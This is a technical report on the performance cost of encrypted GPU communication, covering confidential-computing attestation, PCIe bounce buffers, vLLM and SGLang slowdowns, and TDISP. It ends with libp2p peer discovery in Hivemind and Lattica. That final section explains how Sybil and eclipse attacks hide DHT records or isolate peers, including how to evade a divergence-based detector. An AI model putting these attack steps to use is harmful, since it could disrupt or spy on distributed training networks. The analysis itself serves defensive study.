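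### Why overlap gave little relief

PyTorch normally hides most data-parallel communication time by communicating while the GPU is still computing. It groups gradients into *buckets* (PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel*, 2026). The gradients of the last layers are ready first. As soon as a bucket is full, PyTorch starts an all-reduce on it in the background while the GPU computes the gradients of earlier layers. A bucket holds about 25 MB by default (*MCCL*, 2026), so a 1 GB gradient needs about 40 all-reduces.

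Data-parallel training works very well without encryption. GPT2-XLarge used 142 all-reduces per iteration, which together took at most 2.6% as long as the backward pass, and GraphSAGE used two. Encrypting the messages between four GPUs adds 12 cryptographic operations per GPU to each all-reduce, or 1,704 per iteration for GPT2-XLarge and 24 for GraphSAGE.

Overlap can hide communication only while there is computation to run alongside it. If an ordinary GPT2-XLarge iteration takes one second, the encrypted one takes 41.64 seconds, so even perfect overlap could save at most the one second of ordinary work, or about 2% of the total. The savings in this study may have been smaller, because the encryption and the backward pass competed for the same GPU cores.

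The small batch size makes the GPT-2 slowdowns especially large. The gradient is the same size whether a GPU processes one example or a thousand, so a larger batch adds computation to each iteration but no extra encryption. Lee and colleagues used one example per GPU because of limited memory. A common way around that limit is *gradient accumulation*, in which each GPU processes several small batches in turn, adds up their gradients and exchanges only the total. If each GPU processed 32 examples this way when training GPT2-XLarge, and the computation took 32 times as long, the slowdown with four GPUs would fall from 41.64 times to about 2.3 times. The 41.64 figure therefore comes from an unusually communication-heavy way to train, although larger effective batches aren't always suitable.

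### Larger buckets

The revised paper's remedy is to raise PyTorch's `bucket_cap_mb` setting, which limits bucket size. Larger buckets mean fewer all-reduces and therefore fewer cryptographic operations, although the number of encrypted bytes stays the same. With four GPUs and a 1 GB gradient, 25 MB buckets require 480 operations per GPU, and 100 MB buckets require 120.

The disadvantage is that the first all-reduce has to wait longer for its bucket to fill. Suppose the backward pass takes *T* seconds, each all-reduce has a fixed cost *F*, and encrypting and sending the bytes takes *V* seconds in total. If *V* is longer than *T*, the all-reduces form a queue. With *k* equal buckets, the backward pass and the exchanges together take about

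*T*/*k* + *kF* + *V*

seconds. The first term is the wait for the first bucket, and the second is the fixed cost of all the exchanges. The best number of buckets is √(*T*/*F*).

Suppose a backward pass takes 300 milliseconds and each all-reduce has a fixed overhead of 6 milliseconds, or half a millisecond for each of the 12 operations. For the same 1 GB gradient, 25 MB buckets add about 248 milliseconds to *V*, while 100 MB buckets add 90. A single 1 GB bucket adds 306, because no exchange can begin until the backward pass ends. The best size here is about 140 MB. Smaller buckets would be better if the fixed overhead were lower, so the best setting from one system needs to be measured on another before it is adopted there.

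The first version of the paper predicted that changing the bucket size would have little effect on the findings, because the time to compute authentication tags grows with the size of the bucket. The later experiments showed a larger benefit. With the best bucket size, training on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without encryption, and so still needed about three times as many GPU-hours. The paper's conclusion doesn't specify whether this figure is an average over the models. If it is, changing the bucket size alone cuts the encrypted iteration time by 65%, from 8.68 to 3.03 times the unencrypted time.

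### Other exchanges and other links

Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the ring rather than switching to a tree. In a tree, a GPU in the middle exchanges the whole gradient with one parent and two children. According to the paper, that GPU does 1.5 times as much encryption and decryption as it would in a ring, or three times as much if the summing and distributing phases overlap. But the factor of 1.5 is based on the number of bytes, not the number of operations. If the gradient isn't split further, the middle GPU performs only six cryptographic operations, compared with 12 per GPU in a ring of four and 28 in a ring of eight. If the fixed overhead of each operation caused most of the slowdown, a tree could well be faster, so the recommendation needs a direct test.

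The results also don't carry over to other ways of dividing a model. In the Huawei model described earlier, data-parallel gradients were a tiny share of the traffic, and tensor parallelism made up more than half. Larger gradient buckets don't help tensor parallelism, because its all-reduces usually can't be delayed. Pipeline parallelism has no ring whose fixed overhead grows with each added GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism, which also divides the weights among the GPUs, has to collect those weights before the forward and backward passes. If weights and gradients use the same number format, its total traffic is about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism.

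The study didn't test jobs that span several machines, as those with more than eight GPUs usually do. Lee and colleagues expect the overhead to rise further in such jobs, because data would have to cross PCIe, which they put at about a seventh of NVLink's speed, and pass through the confidential virtual machine on the processor. The processor would decrypt, check and re-encrypt each message. At the 13.9 GB/s ceiling used earlier, handling the 1.5 GB that each GPU sends in the four-GPU example would occupy one processor core for at least 0.2 seconds.

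## Encrypted NVLink on eight Blackwell GPUs

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, encrypt NVLink in hardware, so researchers no longer have to imitate the encryption. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and measured the 10 to 13% training slowdown mentioned above. On the same server, well-configured inference lost about 3% of its throughput. Standard software on a single GPU lost more than a third, even though a single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt.

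### Proving what the server is running

Before sending private data to a rented server, a customer needs evidence that the server's chips are genuine and run the expected software. The hardware provides this evidence through *attestation*, in which it signs a description of itself and the software it has loaded. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which only establishes who holds a key, attestation ties the key to a particular chip and particular firmware.

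*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the process for the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) outline the same sequence for Blackwell and Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

1. *Identity.* During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.

2. *Boot.* The GPU loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. It then derives a second key, for signing reports, from a secret in the chip and hashes of the firmware. Different firmware would produce a different key.

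3. *Key exchange.* NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware. They use the same kind of ephemeral key exchange as TLS.

4. *Report.* A program in the virtual machine requests a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. The program checks the signature and the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version.

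5. *Release.* Programs can use the GPU only if all the checks succeed.

The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's online service can check both reports before the customer sends any secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model. The check usually happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the startup time.

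Attestation can't show that the expected software is free of flaws, and it doesn't cover the whole server. NVLink traffic passes through switches that the provider's software configures. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with B300s, a newer Blackwell model. They point out that customers can't verify the software that configures the switches or the switches' routing tables. The GPUs encrypt data before it reaches a switch, so a dishonest provider shouldn't be able to read it, but could drop or misdirect it.

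### What the server encrypts

The driver and the GPU derive all their session keys from a shared secret. An H100 has 44, with separate keys for different parts of the chip and, in most cases, for each direction. If the driver exits, the keys are lost and the GPU has to be reset before it can agree on new ones. NVIDIA (2025) therefore tells operators to use a setting that keeps the driver loaded. The keys protect two kinds of traffic between the processor and each GPU, and the GPUs need further keys for traffic among themselves.

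**Copies over PCIe.** A GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts the data with AES-GCM and places it in a shared area of memory called a *bounce buffer*. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. Data leaving the GPU takes the same route in reverse.

This makes the processor's encryption speed important. Copies on Asad and Grunseid's server ran at about 10 GB/s, below the single-core ceiling of 13.9 GB/s used in the earlier estimates. Adding threads didn't help, and 16 threads cut the speed of copies to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang recovered some of the lost speed on a B300 by running several processes. A single process copied data to the GPU at 11.3 GB/s, compared with 55.5 GB/s without protection, but several together reached 34.2 GB/s because each had its own encrypted channels. Using parallel channels, they cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter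 model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

The CPU directs the GPU by submitting commands, most of which start a *kernel*, a small program that runs on the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that on the H100, the driver encrypted the contents of its management commands but left most of their metadata readable. Someone who controlled the host could follow the progress of these commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or omit some of them. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA. They couldn't examine how ordinary programs launch kernels, because that software is closed-source.

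Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at or near the link's full speed, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Encryption prevents the NVLink switch from adding up the GPUs' numbers itself during an all-reduce, a feature that NVIDIA calls multicast. A Blackwell switch never has the keys to read the numbers, so the GPUs go back to using a ring or a tree.

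Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption as a new feature, while Yin and Wang say that access controls protect the memory instead. Either way, computation inside the GPU barely slows down. In Yin and Wang's test, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

### The cost of a command and the cost of a byte

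Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine, with the same disks and model files. The protection included Intel's TDX, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so their results include more than the effect of encrypting traffic to and between GPUs. They also restarted the server before each measurement, because an earlier test could leave a GPU in a bad state. An early run without these precautions suggested a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%.

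| Measurement | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting one command to a single GPU | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 12 µs longer |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 11 µs longer |
| NCCL all-reduce, four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| NCCL all-to-all, four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |

The paper's own table gives a drop of 10% for both collective operations, which doesn't match the bandwidths beside it.

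The 12 microseconds per command is a minimum. With all eight GPUs in the virtual machine, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found a similar jump on B300s as soon as they used more than one GPU, and couldn't explain it. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference.

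Asad and Grunseid describe the overhead of encrypted NVLink as a constant rate per byte, but the small write shows that there is also a fixed overhead of about 11 microseconds. At the measured all-reduce speeds, protection adds only about one microsecond per megabyte. The fixed overhead is therefore larger than the per-byte overhead for any message under about 11 MB, if an exchange incurs it only once.

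Verma and Drean measured a fixed added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which they attribute to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware. Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, so encrypting the link probably doesn't cause the delay. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper, so encryption itself may reduce bandwidth by only about five percentage points.

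### Working through one step in vLLM

Each step of text generation requires many commands relative to the amount of computation. Software can reduce the number of commands by recording a sequence of kernels as a *CUDA graph*, which the processor starts with a single command. vLLM breaks its recording at every attention layer, so a step still takes about 185 command submissions.

Asad and Grunseid ran a nine-billion-parameter model in vLLM on one B200 and served eight requests at a time. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. A step produces one token for each request, so it took 8/1,772 seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds, without protection and 8/1,179 seconds, or 6.8 milliseconds, with it. The difference is about 2.3 milliseconds. The cost per command predicts almost the same figure:

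185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

This match is weaker evidence than it seems. Asad and Grunseid calculate the 185 from the slowdown itself and state that it equals the number of pieces, without reporting a separate count. The formula also fits their synthetic test less well. The test's 181 submissions per step should have added 2.2 milliseconds but added 3.7. However, recording the whole step as one graph reduced the added time to 0.09 milliseconds, so separate submissions almost certainly add substantial time.

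Yin and Wang attribute vLLM's losses to a different cause, small copies from the processor to the GPU. They served 128 requests at a time on one B300, where a step took 21.5 milliseconds without protection and 30.2 with it. In their profile, each step had six of these copies, and each copy took about 1.36 milliseconds longer with protection, which accounts for 8.1 of the 8.7 milliseconds added. But combining some of the copies, or reusing the memory they needed, barely helped, so the copies may have spent most of the added time waiting for other work.

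Turning off *asynchronous scheduling* did help. This feature lets the processor prepare the next step while the results of the last one are still returning from the GPU. With protection on, the copy that returns the new tokens blocks the program until it finishes, so nothing overlaps. Without asynchronous scheduling, a step took 26.6 milliseconds unprotected and 26.9 protected, a difference of about 1%.

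Both explanations may be right, each for its own workload. With eight requests, the GPU finishes a step in a few milliseconds, and the processor has difficulty submitting commands fast enough. With 128 requests, the GPU has over 20 milliseconds of work per step, so the processor can submit commands ahead of time, which hides the time spent submitting them. A copy that blocks the processor does more harm in this second case.

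### Inference from one GPU to eight

Asad and Grunseid's other inference tests used SGLang, in its standard form or with patches for confidential GPUs.

| Model and software | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 2,048-token answers | 8 | About 3% |
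| MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |

On one GPU, standard SGLang has the same problem with blocked copies as vLLM. At 64 simultaneous requests, the time per token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. The patch moves the returning copy to a separate worker thread, which waits while the main program continues. Without the patch, a model that can't overlap its steps slowed by only about 2%.

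The researchers split MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, across eight GPUs using tensor parallelism. They sent it prompts of 1,024 tokens, 32 at a time. The performance loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to 10% with 512, 7% with 1,024 and about 3% with 2,048.

These percentages correspond to a roughly constant delay. With 32 requests in progress, the average time for an answer of *L* tokens is 32*L* divided by the server's total throughput. Protection therefore added 0.8 seconds to an answer of 256 or 512 tokens, 1.0 seconds to one of 1,024, and 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to one of 2,048. Most of the delay seems to come from processing the prompts, which is why the percentage loss is smaller for longer answers.

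Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to encrypted all-reduces during prefill, which carry the activations of the whole prompt, but this is probably only part of the explanation. The server processes about 32 prompts in the time it takes to complete one request, so the added time is about 25 milliseconds per prompt. At one microsecond per megabyte, adding 25 milliseconds would take 25 GB of all-reduce traffic, or 24 MB per token. A large model with 100 layers, two all-reduces per layer and 16 KB of activations per token would send only about 3 MB per token. The fixed delay for each command could easily make up the difference, since 800 commands at 31 microseconds each would also add 25 milliseconds.

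With long answers, using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to fewer GPUs taking part in each encrypted all-reduce. With 256-token answers, however, the loss on four GPUs was 15%, so using fewer GPUs didn't help.

The fixed delay that protection adds to small exchanges depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured no slowdown for a single request to MiniMax on eight GPUs. If each token needed 100 all-reduces and each were delayed by 11 microseconds, they would add 1.1 milliseconds, or 19%, to the normal 5.8 milliseconds per token. Their version of SGLang, which uses its own all-reduce and CUDA graphs, must avoid most of that delay. Verma and Drean ran a different model, Kimi K2.6, with unmodified vLLM on eight B300s. Protection increased their time between tokens by 118% for a single request and by 49%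 for 32 requests with long prompts.

How the operator divides the model may also matter. With tensor parallelism in the attention layers, MiniMax's loss rose from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For a larger Qwen model that used only data and expert parallelism, the loss fell from 11% to 2%. This fits Asad and Grunseid's advice to avoid unnecessary tensor parallelism, but the two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs.

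NVIDIA tested the same Qwen model on a B300 server with patched SGLang and reported losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and prompt length. These results are close to Asad and Grunseid's, as expected with similar software. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%.

### Training

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large training runs. Verma and Drean fine-tuned public models with another NVIDIA package, NeMo AutoModel. They report an 18 to 32% loss of throughput, so steps took 22 to 48% longer.

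| Source | Task | GPUs | Throughput lost | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 8 B200 | 10% | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit (bf16) | 8 B200 | 12% | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same model, 8-bit (FP8) | 8 B200 | 19% | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 21% | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 30% | 42% |
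| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 18% | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 32% | 48% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted collective operations. The 41-billion-parameter model's step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds in 16-bit precision. An all-reduce takes about 19% longer at the lower bandwidth, so to explain the whole increase, the GPUs would have to have waited on all-reduces for about 10 of the original 13.95 seconds. The same calculation for the mixture-of-experts model puts all-to-all exchanges at 76% of each step. These shares look too high, although the paper gives no breakdown that could rule them out. Fixed overheads may account for part of the slowdown, or eight GPUs may lose more bandwidth than the four in the NVLink test.

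The measurements also don't support Asad and Grunseid's explanation for FP8, which is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step without reducing the traffic, so communication takes up a larger share. The unprotected FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit one. Protection added 3.5 seconds to it, compared with 1.85 in 16-bit precision, so something in the FP8 version must make protection take longer. One possible cause is the additional small operations that keep 8-bit numbers in range, each of which would incur the fixed overhead. The advice to prefer 16-bit precision still holds, since FP8 was slower with or without protection.

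Verma and Drean's Hopper results are the best evidence that NVLink encryption isn't the main source of overhead in their tests. The H200s sent NVLink traffic unencrypted and still lost 18 to 32% of their performance, about as much as the B300s. The LoRA fine-tuning results are consistent with this. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which reduces the computation in each step but leaves most of the commands and coordination in place, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the step.

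The two groups also used different software, models and GPUs, and Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once with protection and once without. A customer can't tell from these results which figure a new job will come closer to. Testing the job for a few dozen steps with and without protection would show this with little compute.

All the publishers of these figures have a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Tinfoil sells private inference, and Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, promotes the technology. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another vendor. Their figures may still be accurate, and Tinfoil published some very unflattering ones. But independent researchers have had little access to the hardware. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that no cloud provider offered NVIDIA's B100, another Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode.

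### Traffic between servers

None of these tests included a second server. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, its name for RDMA directly to and from GPU memory, as unsupported in confidential mode. So data sent between servers has to go from the GPU through a bounce buffer to the processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and through another bounce buffer to that server's GPU.

Asad and Grunseid describe this route but didn't measure it. Their speed for PCIe copies gives a rough idea of how long it would take. The 256 MB gradient from the earlier examples takes 5.1 milliseconds to cross a 400 Gbit/s link. At 10 GB/s, it would take about 26 milliseconds to leave the first GPU and as long again to enter the second, unless the stages overlapped. Re-encrypting the data for the network would add more time. Services that run prefill and decoding on separate machines would have the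 same problem when transferring the KV cache.

When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink inside a confidential server, NCCL switched to TCP and ran at about 10 MB/s, whereas two GPUs with encrypted NVLink exchanged data at 510 GB/s.

NVIDIA's newer hardware connects more GPUs with NVLink, so larger jobs can run without using an ordinary network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance as without encryption across the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, but gives no measurements. Jobs that need several racks would still have to send data over an ordinary network.

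### What TDISP would change

Bounce buffers are necessary because a confidential virtual machine can't give an outside device access to its private memory. With the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (*TDISP*), which LWN describes as a chapter of the PCI Express specification, the virtual machine would check the device by attestation and then let it read and write private memory directly. Hardware at both ends would encrypt the PCIe link, so a processor core would no longer have to.

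If both the network card and the GPU supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly within the protected boundary, and GPUDirect RDMA could work again. But TDISP covers only connections inside a server, so network traffic would still need its own encryption, such as IPsec in the network card. TDISP also wouldn't restore multicast or make encrypted NVLink faster.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell can use TDISP with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. The software is unfinished, however. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid's server still used bounce buffers with version 595.

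Linux is adding the necessary support in stages. *Linux 6.19* (KernelNewbies, 2026) lists PCIe link encryption among the features of the February release. Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* proposed patches for AMD processors that would stop Linux from forcing TDISP devices to use bounce buffers. Xu's series for Intel processors, also titled *PCI/TSM* (2026), proposed only link encryption, which must be in place before a virtual machine can give a device access to its private memory. Xu submitted the patches in March 2026 and hoped to get them into Linux 7.1, but reviewers were still discussing one of them, *coco/tdx-host*, in July.

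## Hivemind and Lattica: finding and identifying peers with libp2p

Hivemind and Lattica connect machines that may belong to strangers, sit behind home routers and leave without notice, whereas a datacentre operator chooses the machines and knows their addresses. Encryption adds little delay on slow internet links, so the harder problem for each peer is finding and identifying the others.

Hivemind is a PyTorch library for training one large model on hundreds of computers that belong to universities, companies and volunteers. It first appeared in 2020, and GitPedia's *Hivemind* (2026) lists version 1.1.12, from January 2026, as the latest release. Lattica is a newer system, which Yang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Lattica* (2025) as a communication layer for both training and inference. It carries function calls and tensors between peers and distributes new versions of a model, while other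 software handles the machine learning.

Hivemind and Lattica both build on libp2p, a networking library that began as part of the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a public peer-to-peer network for sharing files. A Hivemind job normally forms a separate network, but it finds peers in much the same way as IPFS, on which researchers have tested several attacks.

### Names that come from keys

libp2p uses key-based identities. A peer's name, the *Peer ID*, is in principle a hash of its public key, as libp2p explains. In practice, libp2p's Rust code puts short public keys into the ID directly, up to a limit of 42 bytes, and hashes longer ones with SHA-256. Keys of the common Ed25519 type are short enough to go in whole, while RSA keys are not.

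Anyone who has a Peer ID can check whether a public key belongs to it. An attacker can't feasibly find a second key that matches an existing ID, but can create new IDs with very little computation. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (De Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat, 2025) reports that generating an Ed25519 key pair takes 1.35 microseconds on a laptop processor, which allows about 740,000 new identities a second.

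### The Noise handshake, message by message

According to libp2p's *What are Secure Channels*, QUIC connections have built-in encryption, while TCP connections need a separate handshake, for which libp2p offers TLS 1.3 and Noise. Noise is a framework for building handshakes from a few standard parts.

The libp2p version of Noise gives each peer a Noise key pair in addition to its identity key pair. Most of the identity keys that libp2p supports can't be used in a Noise key exchange, so the peer signs its Noise public key with its identity key. *noise-libp2p* (yusefnapora, 2022) specifies the three messages that the peers exchange when peer A opens a connection to peer B.

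1. A sends a fresh ephemeral public key, unencrypted.

2. B replies with an ephemeral public key of its own. The two ephemeral keys give A and B a shared secret, which B uses to encrypt its Noise public key. B then mixes in a second secret, computed from A's ephemeral key and B's Noise key, and encrypts its identity public key and signature with the result. As Noise Protocol, the framework's specification, explains, A's success in decrypting this part shows that the sender holds B's Noise private key. The signature shows that the holder of B's identity key approved that Noise key.

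3. A sends its own Noise public key, identity key and signature, encrypted in the same way. B checks them as A did.

Both peers now have a key for each direction. A also compares B's identity key with the expected Peer ID, and the comparison fails if an attacker has redirected the connection. If A had no expected Peer ID, it gets B's Peer ID but can't check whether B is the right peer.

The signature covers only the Noise key, not the rest of the handshake. Anyone who connects to B receives a copy of the signature but can't reuse it without B's Noise private key. Anyone who stole that key could pose as B even after B switched to a new one, because the old signature never expires. Under the specification, developers should not save the Noise key to disk and may generate a new one for every connection.

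An early draft by yusefnapora (2019), also titled *noise-libp2p*, put the handshake at one and a half round trips. But peer A can send its first data with the third message, so it waits for only one round trip, as with TLS 1.3. These counts exclude any extra messages the peers exchange to choose a protocol.

After the handshake, Noise splits data into messages of at most 65,535 bytes, each with a 16-byte tag and a 2-byte length. This adds about 70 KB, or 0.03%, to the 256 MB gradient in the earlier examples. The only cipher is ChaCha20-Poly1305, which both encrypts and authenticates data and can run in software on any processor. TLS can instead use AES-GCM, which many processors speed up in hardware, so TLS may be faster between servers, but the choice between them should hardly matter on a home connection of 25 MB/s.

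### A key is not permission to join

The handshake provides mutual authentication, but a stranger with a brand-new key pair passes it as easily as an invited partner.

libp2p's *Security Considerations* describes authentication as only half of what many systems need. libp2p leaves the other half, authorization, to each application because requirements vary so much. The guide suggests treating the Peer ID like a username and the private key like a password. An application can then keep a list of permitted Peer IDs and reject requests from everyone else. Every peer needs a current copy of that list, which becomes inconvenient when peers join and leave all day. Peers can carry signed credentials instead, as in Agora.

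Authorization is optional in Hivemind. Its DHT, described below, accepts a component called an *authorizer*, which signs and checks requests and responses, but according to Hivemind's programming reference there is none by default. Yang and colleagues designed Lattica for permissionless networks, which anyone may join, and describe no admission check.

Open admission suits a volunteer project that wants as many machines as possible, but it greatly weakens the confidentiality that encryption provides, because someone who wants to read the gradients can join the job and receive them as a legitimate participant.

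### Finding peers without a central server

A PyTorch job finds its members through one TCPStore on the machine with rank 0. Hivemind spreads this directory over the peers as a *distributed hash table* (DHT). In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, peers that run experts announce them in the DHT, and peers that are training look there for experts to use.

A new peer needs the address of at least one existing participant, which the user supplies in the `initial_peers` setting. The addresses in Hivemind's guide include a Peer ID as well as an IP address and port, so the new peer can detect an impostor at the same IP address during the handshake. This protection depends on the user getting the address from a trustworthy source. If an attacker can edit the project's web page and substitute another address and Peer ID, newcomers will complete valid handshakes with the attacker's machines.

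Hivemind and IPFS both organize their DHTs with a method called *Kademlia*. Every peer and every record has a number, which is 256 bits long in IPFS. To measure the distance between two numbers, Kademlia compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, an operation called XOR. With four-bit numbers,

1011 XOR 1001 = 0010

so the distance is 2. The distance between 1011 and 0011 is 1000, or 8, because they already differ in the first bit. Two numbers are close if they share many leading bits. This has nothing to do with where the machines are.

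Each peer sorts its contacts into buckets by how many leading bits their numbers share with its own, and keeps up to 20 in each bucket. About half of all peers share no leading bits with it, a quarter share exactly one, and so on. A peer therefore stores contacts for a small sample of the distant peers and most of the near ones.

To find a record, a peer asks the contacts closest to the record's number for peers that are closer still, then asks those. Each step matches at least one more bit of the number, which at least halves the region left to search. With *N* peers, a lookup takes about log₂ *N* steps, or 8 to 9 for 330 peers and about 15 for the 25,000 IPFS peers cited in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues, 2023). Lookups often take fewer steps because each peer can offer up to 20 contacts and the search continues from the nearest.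 Hivemind's guide warns that DHT requests over the internet can still take hundreds of milliseconds or even seconds, and recommends running them in the background.

A peer that publishes a record sends it to the peers whose numbers are closest to the record's. IPFS sends each record to 20 peers, and Hivemind sends it to five by default. Records expire so that the directory doesn't fill up with peers that have left. IPFS keeps records for 48 hours. Hivemind's announcements of experts last five minutes by default, and the peers running the experts have to renew them.

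If two records have the same key, Hivemind's DHT keeps the one that expires later. Without a signature check, an attacker can replace an honest peer's record with a false one that expires far in the future. The DHT will then reject the honest peer's updates because they expire sooner.

### Sybil and eclipse attacks

Sybil attacks are easy in libp2p because creating an identity takes little effort. An attacker can use many identities to hide a particular record or to carry out an *eclipse attack*, which surrounds a particular peer so that it communicates only with nodes the attacker controls.

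Sridhar and colleagues attacked the live IPFS network to hide the records of who has a file, targeting only files they had published themselves. They generated key pairs until they had enough Peer IDs closer to a file's number than any honest peer's, then ran a peer under each ID. When someone announced that they had the file, these peers received the announcement and discarded it. When someone searched for the file, the same peers returned nothing.

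With 45 identities, the attack made 99% of searches fail. In theory 20 should be enough, but different IPFS peers can identify different peers as the 20 closest. The attack ran on one machine and cost $4 on AWS. If honest peers already held announcements of the file, the attack could take up to 48 hours to become fully effective, because those announcements had to expire first.

Generating suitable identities takes almost no time. If *N* honest peers have evenly spread numbers, the closest one to a given record is on average 1/(*N*+1) of the full number range away. In a network of 25,000 peers, about one new identity in 25,000 would land closer than that. Generating 25,000 key pairs takes 0.03 seconds at the speed de Moura Netto and colleagues report.

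A Hivemind network could be easier to attack than IPFS. A Hivemind peer's number in the DHT is set separately from its keys and is random by default, so an attacker can apparently choose any number without generating keys. Under the default settings, five identities with well-chosen numbers would receive every copy of a new record. Announcements made before the attack would expire within minutes, although other peers may have cached copies. These are inferences from Hivemind's documentation, whereas the IPFS figures come from experiments.

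**Detecting the attack, and evading detection.** Sridhar and colleagues proposed a defence based on the fact that honest Peer IDs are random. A peer estimates the size of the network and calculates the share *p*(*x*) of the 20 closest peers that should have exactly *x* leading bits in common with the record. It then compares this with the share *q*(*x*) that it actually finds, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

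*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

*D* is zero if the shares match. In a network of 13,239 peers, about 2% of the 20 closest should share exactly 14 bits with the record. If all 20 did, *D* would be ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, far above the alarm threshold of 0.94. Once *D* exceeds the threshold, the peer contacts every peer in the region where it expects to find 20 honest ones. This works because an attacker can't remove honest peers by adding identities. The researchers detected about 99% of attacks, with false alarms in about 4% of cases where there was no attack.

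De Moura Netto and colleagues found a way to avoid triggering the alarm. The spacing of honest peers varies by chance, so the threshold has to allow for this. In 83 of 100 random samples, *D* was below 0.7. The researchers wrote a program that adds as many identities as possible, as close to the record as possible, without pushing *D* above 0.85. On average, the attacker could take 14 of the 20 closest positions.

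That leaves six honest peers with the true record, but a search may never reach them. Kubo, the main IPFS program, stops searching once it has collected ten records, so each of the attackers' peers answered with ten invented ones. The share of failed searches reached nearly 50% after two days and levelled off at about 80% from the tenth day. The searching peers ran ordinary software without Sridhar and colleagues' defence, which protects searches as well as publication. Using it would probably have made little difference, because the attack stays below the threshold that activates the defence.

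Sridhar and colleagues expected libp2p to adopt their defence in its next release, but de Moura Netto and colleagues reported in May 2025 that IPFS had not adopted it. They propose sending every record to all peers within a calculated distance, without waiting for an attack to be detected. They report that this stops both attacks when combined with lookups along separate paths.

*Total Eclipse of the Heart* (2020) describes an attack on IPFS version 0.4.23 that filled a peer's contact list with the attackers' identities within minutes and usually cut the peer off completely in under an hour. According to de Moura Netto and colleagues, the attackers' peers sent the victim data it hadn't requested. This raised their scores, which IPFS used to judge which connections were useful, so the victim kept them and dropped honest peers.

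In a training job, this attack could do more harm than hiding a record. A newcomer that sees only the attacker's peers will accept whatever weights they send and give them its gradients. The connections will still be encrypted and the handshakes will succeed, because the attacker holds the private keys for those peer IDs.

An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can cut it off from peers without creating fake identities. In *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025), the attacker runs a single node to learn which addresses matter and then blocks the victim's connections to them. Encryption can't prevent this, because the network needs the addresses to deliver packets.

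### Which defences suit a training job

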